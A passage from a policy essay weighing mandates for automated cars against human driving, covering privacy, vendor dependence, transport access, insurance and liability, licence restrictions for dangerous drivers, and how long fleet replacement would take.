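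An automated car also needs cameras and a destination for each trip, so a ban on human driving would make it hard to travel by car without creating a record. Governments could limit how long companies keep the data and who may see it. They would have to do this before a mandate took effect, because afterwards drivers could not avoid the data collection by choosing another kind of car.

Dependence on a few companies seems a more serious problem. Cars that run the same software in effect have the same driver, as Sparrow and Howard point out, so one bad update or cyberattack could affect millions of them. Human drivers also make mistakes, but not all at the same time. People could take over during a failure only if their cars still had controls and they had kept up their driving skills. If the law required automation while only one or two companies had a system that worked well, those companies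 could also charge almost any price.

The effect on access to transport would depend on where people live and what they can afford. Automated cars could give blind people and many older people independence they lack today. Sparrow and Howard expect shared cars to offer most of the convenience of ownership at a fraction of the cost, which may be true in dense cities. In the countryside, shared cars would often drive a long way empty between passengers, so they would cost more and take longer to arrive.

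Poorer people mostly buy used cars. If the law required automation only in new cars, they would pay little at first but would be the last to get the safer cars. A ban on human driving would immediately leave them with cars they could not use, even though they had driven no more dangerously than others. A government that wanted a ban would have to pay for replacements.

### Insurance, liability and repeat offenders

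Charging human drivers for the danger they create would let them decide whether to keep driving. The $27,000 in the example comes to about 13 cents a mile over 200,000 miles. If half of the benefit goes to people outside the car, a charge for external cost would be about 7 cents a mile, or $800 a year for someone who drives 12,000 miles. People who drive less would pay less, and insurers could lower the charge for careful drivers.

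Sparrow and Howard expect part of this to happen without any law, because automated cars will crash less and so cost less to insure. But insurers set premiums to cover the compensation they expect to pay, which for a death is usually far less than $14 million. Human drivers would therefore pay too little through premiums alone, unless governments added a tax or required much more liability coverage. Insurers also need to know how good each company's system is. Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require every company to report its driverless miles by month and location, which would cost far less than any of the mandates.

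Lawsuits could also restrict human driving. Sparrow and Howard imagine an injured pedestrian suing a driver for taking the wheel of a car that could have driven itself more safely, and victims suing carmakers for offering manual controls at all. Carmakers might remove the controls to avoid such suits, and buyers would then lose the choice without a legislative vote. A court would also decide after a single crash, with much less evidence about costs and alternatives than a regulator could gather.

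Restricting only the most dangerous drivers would leave everyone else free to drive. Courts already suspend licenses, but they know that many people will lose their jobs if they cannot drive. In a city with driverless taxis, or once private automated cars are on sale, people banned from driving could still get to work. The table above also suggests that automation is most valuable for the most dangerous drivers. Like breath interlock requirements for people convicted of drunk driving, such a rule would miss dangerous drivers whom the police have never caught, and some of the drivers it covered would ignore it.

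### How long a mandate would take

Americans own roughly 290 million cars and light trucks and buy about 16 million new ones a year, so replacing them all would take about 18 years. If a law required every new car to drive itself from 2035, and new cars steadily replaced old ones, only about half the fleet would be automated by 2044. If automated cars prevented 80 percent of road deaths, the mandate would reduce road deaths by about 4 percent after one year and 22 percent after five. The reductions might come a little faster because people drive newer cars more.

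Sparrow and Howard regret this delay because they believe automated cars would be much safer if they did not have to predict what human drivers will do. They think a quick ban could save tens of thousands of lives, but acknowledge that it would be hard to determine how safe roads with only automated cars are. In 2040, five years after the mandate in this example began, a ban would still take about 210 million cars off the road.
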